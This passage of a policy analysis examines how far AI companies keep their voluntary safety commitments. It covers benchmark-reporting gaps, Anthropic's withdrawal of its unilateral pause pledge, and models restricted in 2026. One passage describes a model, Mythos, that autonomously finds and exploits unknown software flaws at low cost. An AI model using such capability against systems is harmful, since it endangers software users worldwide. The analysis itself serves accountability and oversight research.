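These figures may overstate how much developers withhold. The database may omit settings that a developer disclosed in an appendix, and some recent models don't let users choose a temperature. But evaluators outside the company would face some of the same problems, so these don't fully explain why the developers' entries were less complete.

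Outside checks on benchmark scores are rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% limit in 94 of 181 cases (52%). This doesn't show that developers inflate their results, because the comparison is between organisations of any kind. Some of the gaps are probably due to chance, which the 5% limit doesn't account for.

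The database includes many models whose developers never promised anything, so it doesn't measure compliance. Its best use may be as a baseline. In February 2026 the International Network's members agreed that evaluators should report enough for others to repeat a test. If the share of results reported with the basic settings rose from 3.5% to, say, 30% over the next two years, and rose fastest among evaluators who had endorsed the advice, that would be good evidence that the advice had an effect.

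### Which promises companies keep

The next table puts the results of the two sets of commitments together.

| Promise | Signatories that kept it, on public evidence |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do (White House) | 16 of 16 |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | 12 of 20 |
| Red-team with outsiders (White House) | 8 of 16 |
| Report safety evaluations (White House) | 5 of 16 |
| Red-team every listed type of risk (White House) | 2 of 16 |
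| Hold back a model whose risks exceed the threshold (Seoul) | Unknown |

What a company gains from keeping a promise explains the compliance ranking better than whether the promise is procedural or substantive. Reporting duties are procedural, but they do not all rank near the top. Fewer companies reported safety evaluations than used outside red-teamers, even though writing a report is usually cheaper than commissioning a test. Reporting capabilities helps a company advertise, whereas reporting dangers may alarm its customers. Disclosure rules may therefore not work by themselves, because companies seem to neglect even a light duty when the result could embarrass them and nobody checks.

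The last row is unknown because, to judge it, an outsider would need to see the company's risk assessment, its safeguards and any releases it quietly abandoned. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They propose four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the top two aren't yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

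Even a company that invites auditors can limit what they judge. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy provided for an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", as Stelling and colleagues quote it. A reviewer could confirm that staff had written a report on a model's capabilities and sent it to the board, but the review did not cover whether the report was right to call the model safe. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

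### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The promises most relevant to the dispute over standards attach a consequence to a test result. Anthropic made such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it called a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The company acted on an early part of the policy in May 2025. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold for help with weapons, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards the policy required at that threshold.

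Developers give up more by pausing than by adding safeguards. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause even if competitors did not. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which are procedural.

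Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer stops alone, developers with weaker protections will set the pace. It also said that evaluations often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. This second reason supports the case for improving measurement before setting common thresholds, because a company can't reliably obey a rule to stop at a certain level of danger if its tests can't show whether a model has reached it.

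The first reason depends on how rivals respond. Suppose five developers are each about to release a model with an independent 1% chance of enabling a catastrophe. The total chance is about 4.9%. If one developer pauses and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 3.9%. But if the other four gain customers and hurry, and each one's risk rises to 1.25%, the total returns to 4.9% and the pause has not reduced the risk. Anthropic's case therefore requires that rivals become more dangerous because Anthropic stopped, not just that they keep going.

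The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change, and says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers described a "moving goalpost". In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interprets the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic for explaining its change at length, and contrast this with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

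That explanation also matters for the Seoul commitments, because their clause on holding back dangerous models makes no exception for competition. But the commitments allow companies' approaches to "evolve" if the companies publish their reasons. Anthropic published its reasons, so it followed the procedure for changing its approach, and the change weakened the consequence. To make a threshold last, a forum would have to restrict revisions, for instance by requiring six months' notice or barring changes while a model is under test.

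A pledge to pause is fragile because a company has the strongest reason to rewrite it just before it would apply. The pledge requires nothing while models are weak but becomes very burdensome when one approaches the threshold, whereas a yearly report takes about the same effort every year. Promises to add safeguards fall in between, which may be why Anthropic kept its own in 2025.

Companies might be more likely to keep a joint promise, because each would lose less by stopping. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, however, each proposal applies only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. None of the proposals defines what would trigger a pause,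 what would end it, or who would decide, all of which an evaluation standard with a common threshold would have to specify.

### Models held back in 2026

Developers sometimes hold models back without a binding promise to do so. Within a few months of dropping its pledge, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. Mythos had found thousands of these flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, and some runs cost less than $50. In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol.

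| Model | What happened | Who decided | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | Restricted access | Anthropic | The company's own judgement of what the model could do |
| Fable 5 | Suspended days after release | Commerce Department | An export-control directive that cited national security |
| Sol | Similar restrictions | The public account doesn't attribute them | Not specified |

The Mythos decision is evidence that test results can change what a company does, even at a cost in sales, but it is much weaker evidence that an agreement caused the change. The Seoul commitments would have supported the decision, but they let Anthropic set the threshold. A company that had signed nothing might also have hesitated to sell a cheap way to break into most of the world's computers. Restricting access can also protect a company from lawsuits and give software makers time to fix the flaws. The commitments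 may have helped indirectly, if writing a framework led companies to hire people who look for such dangers.

The Fable 5 order came from a government with legal power, not from a forum. The Commerce Department also houses NIST, but an official there could have followed all of NIST's draft guidance and still not known whether to suspend Fable 5.

There would be better evidence that signing has an effect if a developer delayed a release because a test result reached a limit in the text it had signed, while a similar developer that hadn't signed went ahead. Neither the Mythos nor the Fable 5 case fits that description, and no multi-stakeholder forum has yet published a common limit that a developer could cite.
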